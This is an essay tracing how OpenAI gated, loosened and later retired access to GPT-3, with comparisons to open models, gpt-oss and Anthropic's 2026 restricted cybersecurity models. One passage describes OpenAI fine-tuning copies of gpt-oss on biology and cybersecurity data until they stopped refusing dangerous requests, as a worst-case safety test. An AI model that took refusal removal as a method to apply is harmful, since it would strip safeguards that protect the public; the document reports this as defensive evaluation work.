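Journalists disagree about how much Microsoft and the API contributed to the split. A press report that Matuschak quotes cited two people familiar with the split, and attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that the investment and the release of GPT-3 were both important reasons for the group's distrust of Altman. She says the quarrel was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. One of those who left told her that they had to hurry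 because the cost of training a competitive model kept rising.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin gave a third account in the Wall Street Journal in 2026, which To Vima republished. They acknowledge the safety concerns but write mostly about personal conflicts, and they do not name the API or the Microsoft deal as a cause. Amodei had considered quitting as early as 2017, when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. He and Daniela later kept Brockman off the language model project. Altman once accused the pair of plotting against him and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it.

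By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing, which started another fight. At the end of the year he went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

These quarrels began well before the API, so the launch cannot have caused the split by itself. But Hagey and Jin also describe a long memo that Amodei wrote in his final weeks at OpenAI. He divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by building and selling products, and "public good" companies, which study safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company. OpenAI had launched the API, its first commercial product, only that June, so Amodei must have had it at least partly in mind.

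He accepted some commerce and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He also did not want OpenAI to publish its largest models. In 2023 he told Fortune that he strongly supported small open-source models but worried about more powerful ones, which are harder to control. The disagreement seems to have been about how fast to sell and who got to decide. Anthropic finished training the first version of its Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, which fits this interpretation.

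Hao's account and the founders' own can be reconciled if the Microsoft deal and the API led Amodei's group to stop trusting Altman, though Hagey and Jin's reporting suggests that the group had many other reasons to distrust him. The founders may also have had a reason to say little about Microsoft, because by 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from investors including Google and Amazon, which also sell cloud computing. In February 2026, Amodei acknowledged that his own company was struggling with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

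## How the gate was loosened and what OpenAI learned, November 2021 to 2022

OpenAI removed most of its advance checks on GPT-3 in less than a year. In November 2021 it stopped vetting people before they could try the model, and by November 2022 it had stopped asking developers to submit their applications for review. From then on it relied mainly on finding violations after they happened. During this period it also published an account of the misuse it had seen, which helps show whether it had been guarding against the right risks.

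| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Added content guidelines to its rules on types of application |
| 18 November 2021 | Ended the waiting list in supported countries |
| 19 January 2022 | Simplified the rules on copywriting and article writing |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganised its rules around "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | Arranged the rules by category of application |
| 1 September 2022 | Cut prices by up to two thirds |
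| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications |

Six of these dates come from the change log on OpenAI's usage policies page. The company announced the end of the waiting list and the price cut separately. A notice on the old review form sends developers to a "simplified App Review form", though the March change is not described as a simplification in the log.

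### Open sign-up and the rules on content

OpenAI said progress on safeguards had allowed it to drop the waiting list. It cited newer models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter for developers, its ability to monitor for misuse, and its review of applications before they went live. Anyone in a supported country could now experiment with the API, but developers still needed approval to open a product to the public. OpenAI ended that review within a year.

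The new content guidelines applied to text from any product. Developers could not knowingly generate nine kinds of content or let others knowingly do so.

| Category | What OpenAI banned |
|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing or encouraging hatred based on identity |
| Harassment | Text intended to threaten, bully or harass someone |
| Violence | Glorifying violence or celebrating suffering |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders |
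| Adult | Text meant to arouse, or advertising for sexual services; sex education was exempt |
| Political | Campaign material and attempts to influence the political process |
| Spam | Bulk messages that nobody asked for |
| Deception | False or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Attempts to produce viruses, ransomware and similar software |

Some of these rules were very broad. A crime novelist could use GPT-3 to describe a murder, as long as the text did not glorify it, but could not use it to depict a suicide at all. The political rule, read literally, covered a letter asking a local councillor for a cycle lane.

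OpenAI could recognise some banned content, such as racist abuse, from the text alone, but not spam. A paragraph about vitamin pills is an advertisement on a shop's website but spam when emailed to a million strangers, and OpenAI would see the paragraph but not the emails. It might notice an account requesting a million variations, but a spammer could also generate one paragraph and send a million copies.

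The AI Dungeon dispute earlier that year had already tested OpenAI's ability to enforce content rules. The game's makers recall in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that they had to write their own filters in a hurry or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked ordinary fantasy violence. The filters they wrote wrongly banned some players. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported that more than 6,000 people joined the chat server of NovelAI, a competitor using an open model outside OpenAI's control.

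Steven Adler, who then led OpenAI's product safety team, later explained the ban on adult content in a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He wrote that the company settled on the ban after months of debate about users' freedom. The staff, he wrote, worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, rather than about erotica itself. This worry and the limits of OpenAI's filters may both have contributed to the ban, but in 2021 developers heard only about the filters' limits.

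### The misuse OpenAI had found

In March 2022, Miles Brundage, Adler and six colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content, especially influence operations (organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion), and for people writing malware with Codex. Customers also misused the models in many other ways that OpenAI had not anticipated or had expected to be less common. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

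Since GPT-2, OpenAI had thought of misuse as mass-producing text to deceive the public. The role-play did not fit that description, because people acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may not intend anyone else to read it. Medical spam came closer, but the spammers wanted to sell pills rather than influence elections.

OpenAI also reconsidered one of its main precautions, a limit on how much text an application could produce at once. It had set the limit because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. In a pilot that allowed a small number of customers to generate longer text, it found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts might be more dangerous, because people can use them to draw attention to misleading content. The pilot gave some support to developers who had complained that their blog tools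 could not write whole posts. OpenAI had simplified its rules on copywriting and articles six weeks before publishing the report, possibly because of the pilot, though it did not connect the two.

The pilot is weak evidence about determined spammers, because OpenAI was working closely with the customers involved and they had good reason to follow its rules. OpenAI did not publish the number of customers or the rate of violations. Still, if the limits made little difference among ordinary customers, they inconvenienced many people for little benefit.

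The company also admitted mistakes. It had thought of GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have. This supports Cameron, the employee Shevlane interviewed, who recalled that the API began as a research tool. Unsafe training data also affected users. According to AI Dungeon, both OpenAI's base model and the data that the game's makers had added contained unsafe material. The game sometimes wrote forbidden scenes by itself, and the makers banned some players for text those players had not written.

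OpenAI had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Even though it could see the traffic, harm was hard to measure. Existing academic tests were often too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, or too broad, grouping every problem under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted GPT-3 to write. The tests also missed erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse. The company built its own classifiers for erotica, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter the training data for later models.

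OpenAI knew even less about the wider effects on society. Some copywriters and people who summarised documents had become much more productive, and other people had sometimes lost their jobs as a result, but OpenAI could not estimate the net effect. Its internal studies of social impact had often "raised more questions than answers".

OpenAI's research on long-term safety led to InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred these to the original models, and OpenAI concluded that safety and usefulness often go together, which suited its commercial interests. Rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. Hao's sources had complained about much the same development, because they felt that OpenAI had turned their safety research into a product. OpenAI acknowledged that usefulness to a customer can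 conflict with benefit to society. It gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which helps the people publishing the text but can make the information available to everyone else worse.

### How far the evidence goes

The report is good evidence that people misused GPT-3, that OpenAI caught some of them, and that the company had misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. Its admissions are fairly believable because it had little to gain by inventing them. In 2020, OpenAI had correctly predicted that working with customers would show it what goes wrong in practice.

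But nobody can work out from the report how common misuse was. The "hundreds of actors" might have been developers, or people using the developers' products, and OpenAI did not say how many of either it had or how many offenders it might have missed. Three hundred offenders would be 1% of 30,000 developers but only one in 10,000 of three million users. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

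The danger from influence operations is similarly unclear, since OpenAI did not say how many it had found. If it found very few, it may have kept propagandists away by vetting applicants and blocking political uses. Propagandists may also have used GPT-3 without OpenAI noticing, or had no interest in it.

OpenAI wrote that it had reduced harm "compared to a more hands-off approach", but it had never released GPT-3 that way, so the claim rests on judgement rather than a comparison. It may well be true, especially for crude misuse. OpenAI added that other developers should not necessarily copy its approach.

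Everything in the report also came from OpenAI, which ran the service. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which could have let outsiders check some of its claims. In the essay that DT Next reprinted more than three years later, Adler was still asking the company to publish regular figures, now about mental health risks. He complained that the statistics it had just released included no earlier numbers for comparison.

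### From approving applications to detecting violations

By late October 2022, developers no longer had to submit a detailed form and wait for a decision. OpenAI's App Registration form, whose wording matches the October rule, asked for about two sentences describing the product and a video of under two minutes. The older form had asked for a video of each feature, including an inappropriate input. Developers could launch as soon as they submitted the new form, provided they followed the rules and sent OpenAI an ID for each end user. The IDs could help OpenAI tell whether banned text came from one person or from an application's users in general. If it came from one person, OpenAI could ask the developer to deal with them before it considered shutting down the whole product.

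Fifteen days after introducing the October rule, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications. In a notice that a developer quoted in the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* on the company's forum, OpenAI said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse" and easier for developers. The imaginary bicycle maker could now open its repair tool to every customer without telling OpenAI what it had built.

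Removing the review could plausibly prevent more misuse, because reviewers saw only what developers chose to show them, and the developers most worth stopping were also the most likely to lie. By monitoring the API, OpenAI could see what a product was producing. Its staff also no longer had to review large numbers of harmless applications. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*, the company later said that "the overwhelming majority of apps" had passed review.

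The reviews may still have been useful despite that approval rate. Developers could read the rules beforehand, so most would not bother submitting a product that OpenAI plainly banned, but more might try to launch one if they knew nobody would check. Reviewers could also notice problems that did not appear in the generated text, such as a website that let customers believe a doctor was answering them. Monitoring might catch a violation only after somebody had read the text.

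Developers had mixed feelings about the change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one welcomed the end of long delays, which had occurred even though OpenAI advertised a response within two business days. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood a rule. The old review, though a nuisance, had told developers whether OpenAI would allow their product. In the thread about registration, people could not work out whether OpenAI allowed products that asked customers to supply their own API keys.

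Under rules that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI again requires advance approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. A company that only uses a model to power a feature of its own product does not need approval. OpenAI's reviewers made a similar distinction in 2020, when they worried most about open-ended applications.

### The price cut

OpenAI also made GPT-3 much cheaper from 1 September 2022. Angela (2022) announced the new prices on the company's forum, in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, and attributed them to progress in running the models efficiently.

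| Model, largest first | Old price per 1,000 tokens | New price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| Curie | 0.6 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Babbage | 0.12 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Ada | 0.08 cents | 0.04 cents |

The bicycle maker's 6 million tokens a month would have cost $400 on the best plan available in October 2020. With Davinci, they would have cost $360 just before the price cut and $120 after it. Customers who had fine-tuned a model got no reduction. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API* calculated that a fine-tuned model would now cost four to six times as much as the standard version, up from twice as much.

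VentureBeat also argued that the growing number of competitors was pushing companies like OpenAI to accept lower profits. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* gave the example of Eteria, which offered BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's savings on computing made the price cut possible, and competition gave it a reason to pass those savings on.

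Cheaper text was useful to spammers too. OpenAI cut the price of having Davinci write a 150-token message from 0.9 cents to 0.3, not counting the prompt, less than two months before it let developers launch without approval.

### Better safeguards or commercial pressure

OpenAI's safeguards largely improved before it loosened the gate, as would be expected if the improvements were the reason for loosening it. In April 2021, seven months before the waiting list ended, OpenAI discovered the abusive AI Dungeon stories with a new monitoring system, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). On 10 August 2022, eleven weeks before developers could launch without approval, OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, a faster and more accurate service for checking text (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022).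 Developers could use it for free on anything the API generated.

However, the endpoint covered only sexual, hateful and violent text and text promoting self-harm. It did not cover harassment, political content, spam, deception or malware, so it would not have caught the medical spam OpenAI had reported in March. OpenAI had other ways to detect misuse, including manual monitoring, but the endpoint alone could not adequately replace application reviews.

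Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI ended its waiting list. In August 2021 the Israeli startup AI21 Labs let anyone sign up to try its language models, and advertised that "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone". A month later, VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3’s waitlist* suggested AI21's service to people waiting for OpenAI. The Toronto startup Cohere made its service generally available on 15 November, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021) reported. OpenAI dropped its waiting list three days later. It probably took longer than three days to decide, especially since it also dated its new content guidelines 15 November, but it had had three months to respond to AI21.

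Competition explains the end of application review less well. AI21 let anybody experiment, but it still required developers to apply if they wanted to serve many customers. By the summer of 2022, open models gave impatient developers another way to avoid review, so OpenAI may have worried about losing them. OpenAI stopped registering applications three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot, on 30 November 2022, so it was not reacting to ChatGPT's success.

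Open models also make it harder to separate the two explanations. They gave customers an alternative to OpenAI and reduced the safety benefit of strict rules, since anyone OpenAI turned away could use another model. A company that cared only about misuse might therefore have loosened its rules at about the same time as one that cared only about revenue.

By March 2023 OpenAI was giving both explanations itself. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, it wrote that better automated monitoring had allowed it to remove the pre-launch review. Altman mentioned the removal in a post, reproduced by Gizmodo (2023), about making the company's terms "more developer-friendly". According to Engadget, Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, had told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers".

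Better monitoring probably made the changes possible, while competition affected when OpenAI ended the waiting list and cut its prices. OpenAI probably ended application review because reviews took effort and seldom led to refusals. Its explanation did not include figures on violations before and after October 2022, which would show whether monitoring worked better than advance approval.

### Principles shared with Cohere and AI21 Labs

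Three months after its report on misuse, OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) with two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The three companies recommended that developers prohibit harmful uses, build systems to enforce their rules, evaluate their models, reduce bias in training data, and document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. They also called for diverse teams, public reports on lessons learned, and decent conditions for workers who review a model's output, including the right to refuse particular tasks.

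Common standards could have made caution less of a commercial disadvantage, since a strict company is less likely to lose business to competitors that are equally strict. But the principles were voluntary and set no minimum requirements, and the companies appointed no one to check compliance. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on large AI models, called the principles a first step and wanted universities and civil society to help write more detailed ones. He argued that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

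The companies had based the principles on their experience with APIs but hoped the principles would also help developers who published their models' weights. Those developers could document a model's weaknesses or filter its training data, but they could not use the recommended rate limits or monitoring once people had downloaded the model.

OpenAI and its partners listed "application approval prior to production access" among the ways a company might enforce its rules. OpenAI stopped requiring that approval less than five months later.

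## Release practice after GPT-3, 2021 to 2026

By withholding GPT-3's weights, OpenAI kept most people from obtaining a model of that quality for about two years. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. DeepMind, a Google AI laboratory, had a better model called Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but did not release it. Nobody shared a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper.

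Connor Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open replica of GPT-3. On 9 June 2021 the group released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that anyone could download, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) reported that it performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size. On 9 February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights (EleutherAI, 2022). In May 2022 Meta released its OPT models, which were built to match GPT-3's sizes (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Meta published versions with up to 66 billion weights, but gave the full-sized OPT-175B only to researchers who asked for it. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, came out on 12 July 2022, and anyone who accepted its licence could download it (Hugging Face, *Introducing The World's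 Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, 2022). Rethink Priorities thought GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced that August, was probably better than GPT-3, but noted that people needed approval to download it.

OpenAI's lead lasted longer than its staff had expected. Cameron, the employee Shevlane interviewed, expected it to last a year at best, and EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* cited an OpenAI estimate of about six months. Withholding the weights therefore probably offered some protection against misuse, but that protection weakened in stages. A spammer who needed only passable paragraphs could use GPT-J a year after the API opened, and from July 2022 could run BLOOM without being monitored. Rethink Priorities estimated that someone with their own copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's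 API, although setting it up might take a very good computer science graduate three months.

EleutherAI thought that putting GPT-3 behind an API had the hallmarks of "security theatre", because it cost a large company almost nothing. It repeated Leahy's point that the paper had done nearly all the damage. It added that most of the harm would come from the most dangerous 1% of actors, and that nobody could keep the technology from well-funded actors. It also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could.

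EleutherAI's volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3. Their GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many weights. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only companies with more than $10 million, or their partners, had built anything comparable. But this evidence also supports EleutherAI's point about rich actors, who could build their own models. OpenAI's decision hampered people who could not afford to train a model, a group that probably includes most spammers but not governments.

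OpenAI's decision also influenced other developers. *Publication decisions for large language models*, part of the same series as the Rethink Priorities summary, reports that AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur followed OpenAI in offering their models through APIs. The teams behind GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM reacted against the decision by giving wider access to their models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the group's founders felt OpenAI had stifled research by not releasing GPT-3. Some of the models that ended OpenAI's lead were therefore built partly because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 closed.

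### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed, with GPT-3 as the main early example, that developers offer controlled interaction with an AI system instead of publishing it. The controls should prevent harmful uses and stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering or copying the system.

He argued that a model's weights are both information and a tool, and that a developer can share the tool without the information. Some laboratories already do something similar with DNA. They check that nobody is ordering the parts of a weapon, print the requested sequences, and give the customer the DNA but not the machine that printed it.

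Publishing only part of the information works much less well, because people who know enough to do useful things with a model usually know enough to do harmful ones. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the final piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

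Shevlane used the term "use controls" for rules on who may use a system and for what. A developer who doesn't want a model to give medical diagnoses could leave medical text out of its training data or refuse accounts to people who want diagnoses. Either restriction fails if users can retrain the model or build their own copy, so the developer must also control modification and reproduction. OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3 by reviewing applications, and relied on private weights and quotas to stop people altering or copying the model. GPT-2's staged release does not count as structured access, because people could do as they liked with any version they downloaded.

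Controlling access to a model gives its developer a lot of power, and the developer may have a commercial interest in how it is used. Shevlane replied that publishing the weights does not distribute that power, because everyone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. Free access may also help people who are already powerful. For example, employees cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. He wanted governments or independent bodies to set standards for access, and suggested a central repository whose experts would decide who could use which model.

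This is a good argument for regulated access, but a weaker defence of GPT-3's gated release, because OpenAI wrote the rules and judged the applications itself. The surveillance example also doesn't fit language models very well. A small company with its own copy of BLOOM is less dependent on OpenAI, even if it has no influence over other copies.

### GPT-3 on Solaiman's scale

Shevlane mostly contrasted controlled access with publication. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) divided release options into six levels. She had been first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and was by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

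| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| API | Access from their own programs, which the developer can limit and monitor | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
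| Fully open | Everything, including the training data | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Developers can also make hosted, API or downloadable access either public or gated, meaning limited to approved people.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through a gated API, and Solaiman noted that customers could only send queries. The September 2020 licence to Microsoft did not change API customers' access, but it gave Microsoft something like gated downloadable access, with Microsoft as the only approved recipient. In November 2021, OpenAI opened the API to the public for experimenting, but launching products still required approval.

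The scale describes well what any one person could do with GPT-3, but after September 2020 the model belonged at two levels at once. Shevlane's suggestion that developers give different users different levels of access fits this better. However, he had in mind giving more access to users who could be trusted not to misuse a model, whereas Microsoft qualified mainly through its investment.

Solaiman also found that developers had generally kept publishing language models with fewer than six billion parameters, while large companies restricted access to their more powerful ones. OpenAI was therefore stricter than most developers in withholding even the smallest versions of GPT-3.

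### What researchers could learn through an API

Whether API access is enough for research depends on the research question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, concluded that a closed model is enough to show that some model can do a particular task. Researchers can also use one to measure or compare performance, but only if they know which version they tested and what the company had added to it. To study how a model works internally, they need its weights and sometimes its training data.

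GPT-3's API users had neither, and they could not be sure they were testing GPT-3 alone. Michaelov and colleagues describe the original GPT-3 as a model that OpenAI served without the hidden instructions and filters that surround later chatbots. Zhang and colleagues were less sure of this when they compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B in 2022. They asked both models to recognise hate speech after seeing a few examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OPT-175B scored 0.759 and GPT-3 scored 0.354.

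"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" (2022) gives two possible explanations for why OPT-175B detected hate speech better than GPT-3 did through the API. OpenAI may have added safety controls to the API that were not in the model described in the GPT-3 paper, and OPT-175B may have benefited from the large amount of unmoderated social media in its training data. With GPT-3's weights, Meta's researchers could have tested the first explanation by running the model themselves.

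Solaiman reports that people outside OpenAI used a testing tool from EleutherAI to infer the undisclosed sizes of the models behind the API. But OpenAI later stopped giving API users the probabilities that its GPT-3.5 models assigned to each token, according to *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024). Researchers use these probabilities to check, for instance, whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Asking the model for its own estimate is a poor substitute, because the model has no access to those probabilities.

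*Publication decisions for large language models* acknowledged that APIs already met much of the demand for research on how models behave, but its author guessed that wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would allow at least twice as much relevant research.

### The retirement of GPT-3

API users also depended on OpenAI to keep a model running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw its code-writing model, Codex. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. One team was halfway through an experiment with beginning programmers when it learned of the shutdown, as it recounted in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024). OpenAI postponed the shutdown until early 2024 after public complaints, but the team advised other researchers not to use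 proprietary models.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw the original GPT-3 models (davinci, curie, babbage and ada) about six months later, on 4 January 2024. It would withdraw their later instruction-following versions, such as text-davinci-003, on the same day. OpenAI repeated the date in an email that a customer posted on its forum under the title *PSA*. Another customer complained in *Old models are already gone* of losing access before that date. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 for about three and a half years when it withdrew the models.

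OpenAI planned to automatically switch programs that called "davinci" to davinci-002, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* page lists as a replacement for both curie and davinci. Despite its name, davinci-002 is a different model. It can write up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the longest passage GPT-3 could handle. A researcher who reran an old program might therefore get different results without realising why. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gave 28 September 2026 as davinci-002's last day.

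People can still read the papers that used GPT-3 and check any data the researchers saved, but they cannot repeat the experiments on the same model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gives the example of Johnson and Obradovich, who could not resubmit the prompts from their published study once text-davinci-003 was no longer available.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 63 biomedical papers that used GPT-3, 32 of which were published after OpenAI retired the model. Readers could not have repeated the experiments in those 32 papers even on the day of publication. The researchers took the models' names from abstracts, so some of the 32 may have used a later relative of GPT-3 that was still available.

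Model retirement is a problem for research well beyond GPT-3. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models across 5,242 papers. In 42% of them, the company had retired the model by publication or would retire it within two years.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) found that studies fail to replicate mostly for familiar reasons, such as missing files and poor documentation, rather than because models were retired. Only a third of the studies it examined reported the temperature setting. Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models, and the one researchers could do least about afterwards.

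On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, about the same notice as it had given for GPT-3. Six months gives a business time to move to another model, but it does not help anyone who wants to check a result the following year.

OpenAI could have solved this problem for GPT-3 by publishing the weights when it retired the models. It had not done so by August 2025, when it described two new models as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and there is no sign that it has since. The reasons it gave in 2020 for withholding the weights mostly no longer apply. It no longer sells GPT-3, many more organisations can run a model of that size, and anyone planning misuse can download a better model. OpenAI may have other reasons, such as the risk that people could extract personal information or copyrighted text from the weights.

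### Access between an API and a download

Researchers have asked for something between these extremes. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that an outside researcher could send a developer a tool for examining a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. The researcher would learn how the model worked without being able to copy it.

Four years later, this kind of access was still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, which means sending inputs and studying outputs, from "gray-box" and "white-box" access, which let outsiders examine progressively more of a model's internals. Auditors may also need other material, such as training data, source code, or a version of the model without safety training. In practice, they often got only API access, and only if the developer agreed, much like academics with GPT-3 in 2020.

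Some outside standards are emerging, as Shevlane hoped. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access based on how much of the model evaluators can use, what the company tells them and how much time they have. The levels correspond to requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If companies adopted such levels, outsiders could at least tell whether an evaluator had studied a model properly or had only sent it questions for a few days.

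### gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download them, alter them and use them commercially. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, on reasoning tests.

OpenAI argued in 2020 that GPT-3 was too big for most people to run. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights, two thirds as many as GPT-3, but it runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. It fits because OpenAI stores most of the weights in about half a byte each, for a total of roughly 60 GB. GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB and would need five such processors. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 GB of memory.

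OpenAI wanted its open models to help people who could not afford its commercial ones or needed to keep data on their own computers, including small organisations and users in poorer countries. It hoped that researchers would use the open models to study safety. It also wanted the world to build on open models made in the United States, which it called "democratic AI rails".

The release also had a commercial side. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) observed that OpenAI was getting off the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private. OpenAI recommended its API to customers who needed features the open models lacked. The release resembles Altman's proposal, in a 2022 email, to give away a model well short of the company's best, although competition from open models was much greater by 2025.

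OpenAI could not take the weights back once it released them, so it first tried to find out what the worst user might do with them. It trained copies of the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, until they no longer refused dangerous requests in those fields. The copies still did not reach the danger level OpenAI classes as "high". Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

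This was a much more direct test than watching web forums for misuse, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. But it covered only biology and cybersecurity, and only techniques OpenAI thought to try. It did not address spam or propaganda, the dangers OpenAI had emphasised in 2019 and 2020. By 2025 the company evidently no longer considered those dangers enough reason to withhold a model far better than GPT-3.

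### Access by application in 2026

As companies became less worried about models that could write fluent text, they began to restrict models that could help people attack computers or make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The company gave access only to a small group of vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Solakuti's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5*.

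In June Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reported that the models were identical apart from their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic automatically passed high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that only a small group of partners could use it.

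Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 is generally available, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic restricts access on the same principle OpenAI used in 2020. It keeps the weights, decides who gets access and can withdraw that access later. Both Claude models are at the API level on Solaiman's scale, though one is public and the other is gated.

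The restrictions were much narrower in 2026 than in 2020. OpenAI had restricted all of GPT-3, so the imaginary bicycle maker had to join a waiting list for a tool that answered questions about gears. In 2026 the bicycle maker could sign up for Fable 5.2 and would probably never notice the safeguards. Anthropic also had better evidence of danger than OpenAI did. The GPT-3 paper reported little immediate danger, whereas Mythos could break into software that people had believed secure.

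Anthropic also has to make a harder judgement about applicants than OpenAI did. OpenAI steered customers away from risky uses, so a reviewer could approve the bicycle tool without knowing much about its maker. Organisations apply for Mythos because they want the risky abilities, usually to find flaws in their own software before someone else does. An attacker would want the same abilities and could describe the same project, so Anthropic has to rely more on who the applicant is.

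Caution is easier to separate from commercial motives in this case. Anthropic could protect its sales by keeping the weights private, but it added restrictions on Mythos that lost it some customers. This is fairly good evidence of real concern, though withholding a model as too dangerous also attracts publicity, as critics complained about GPT-2. As with GPT-3, the restrictions will lose much of their value once someone publishes an equally capable model.

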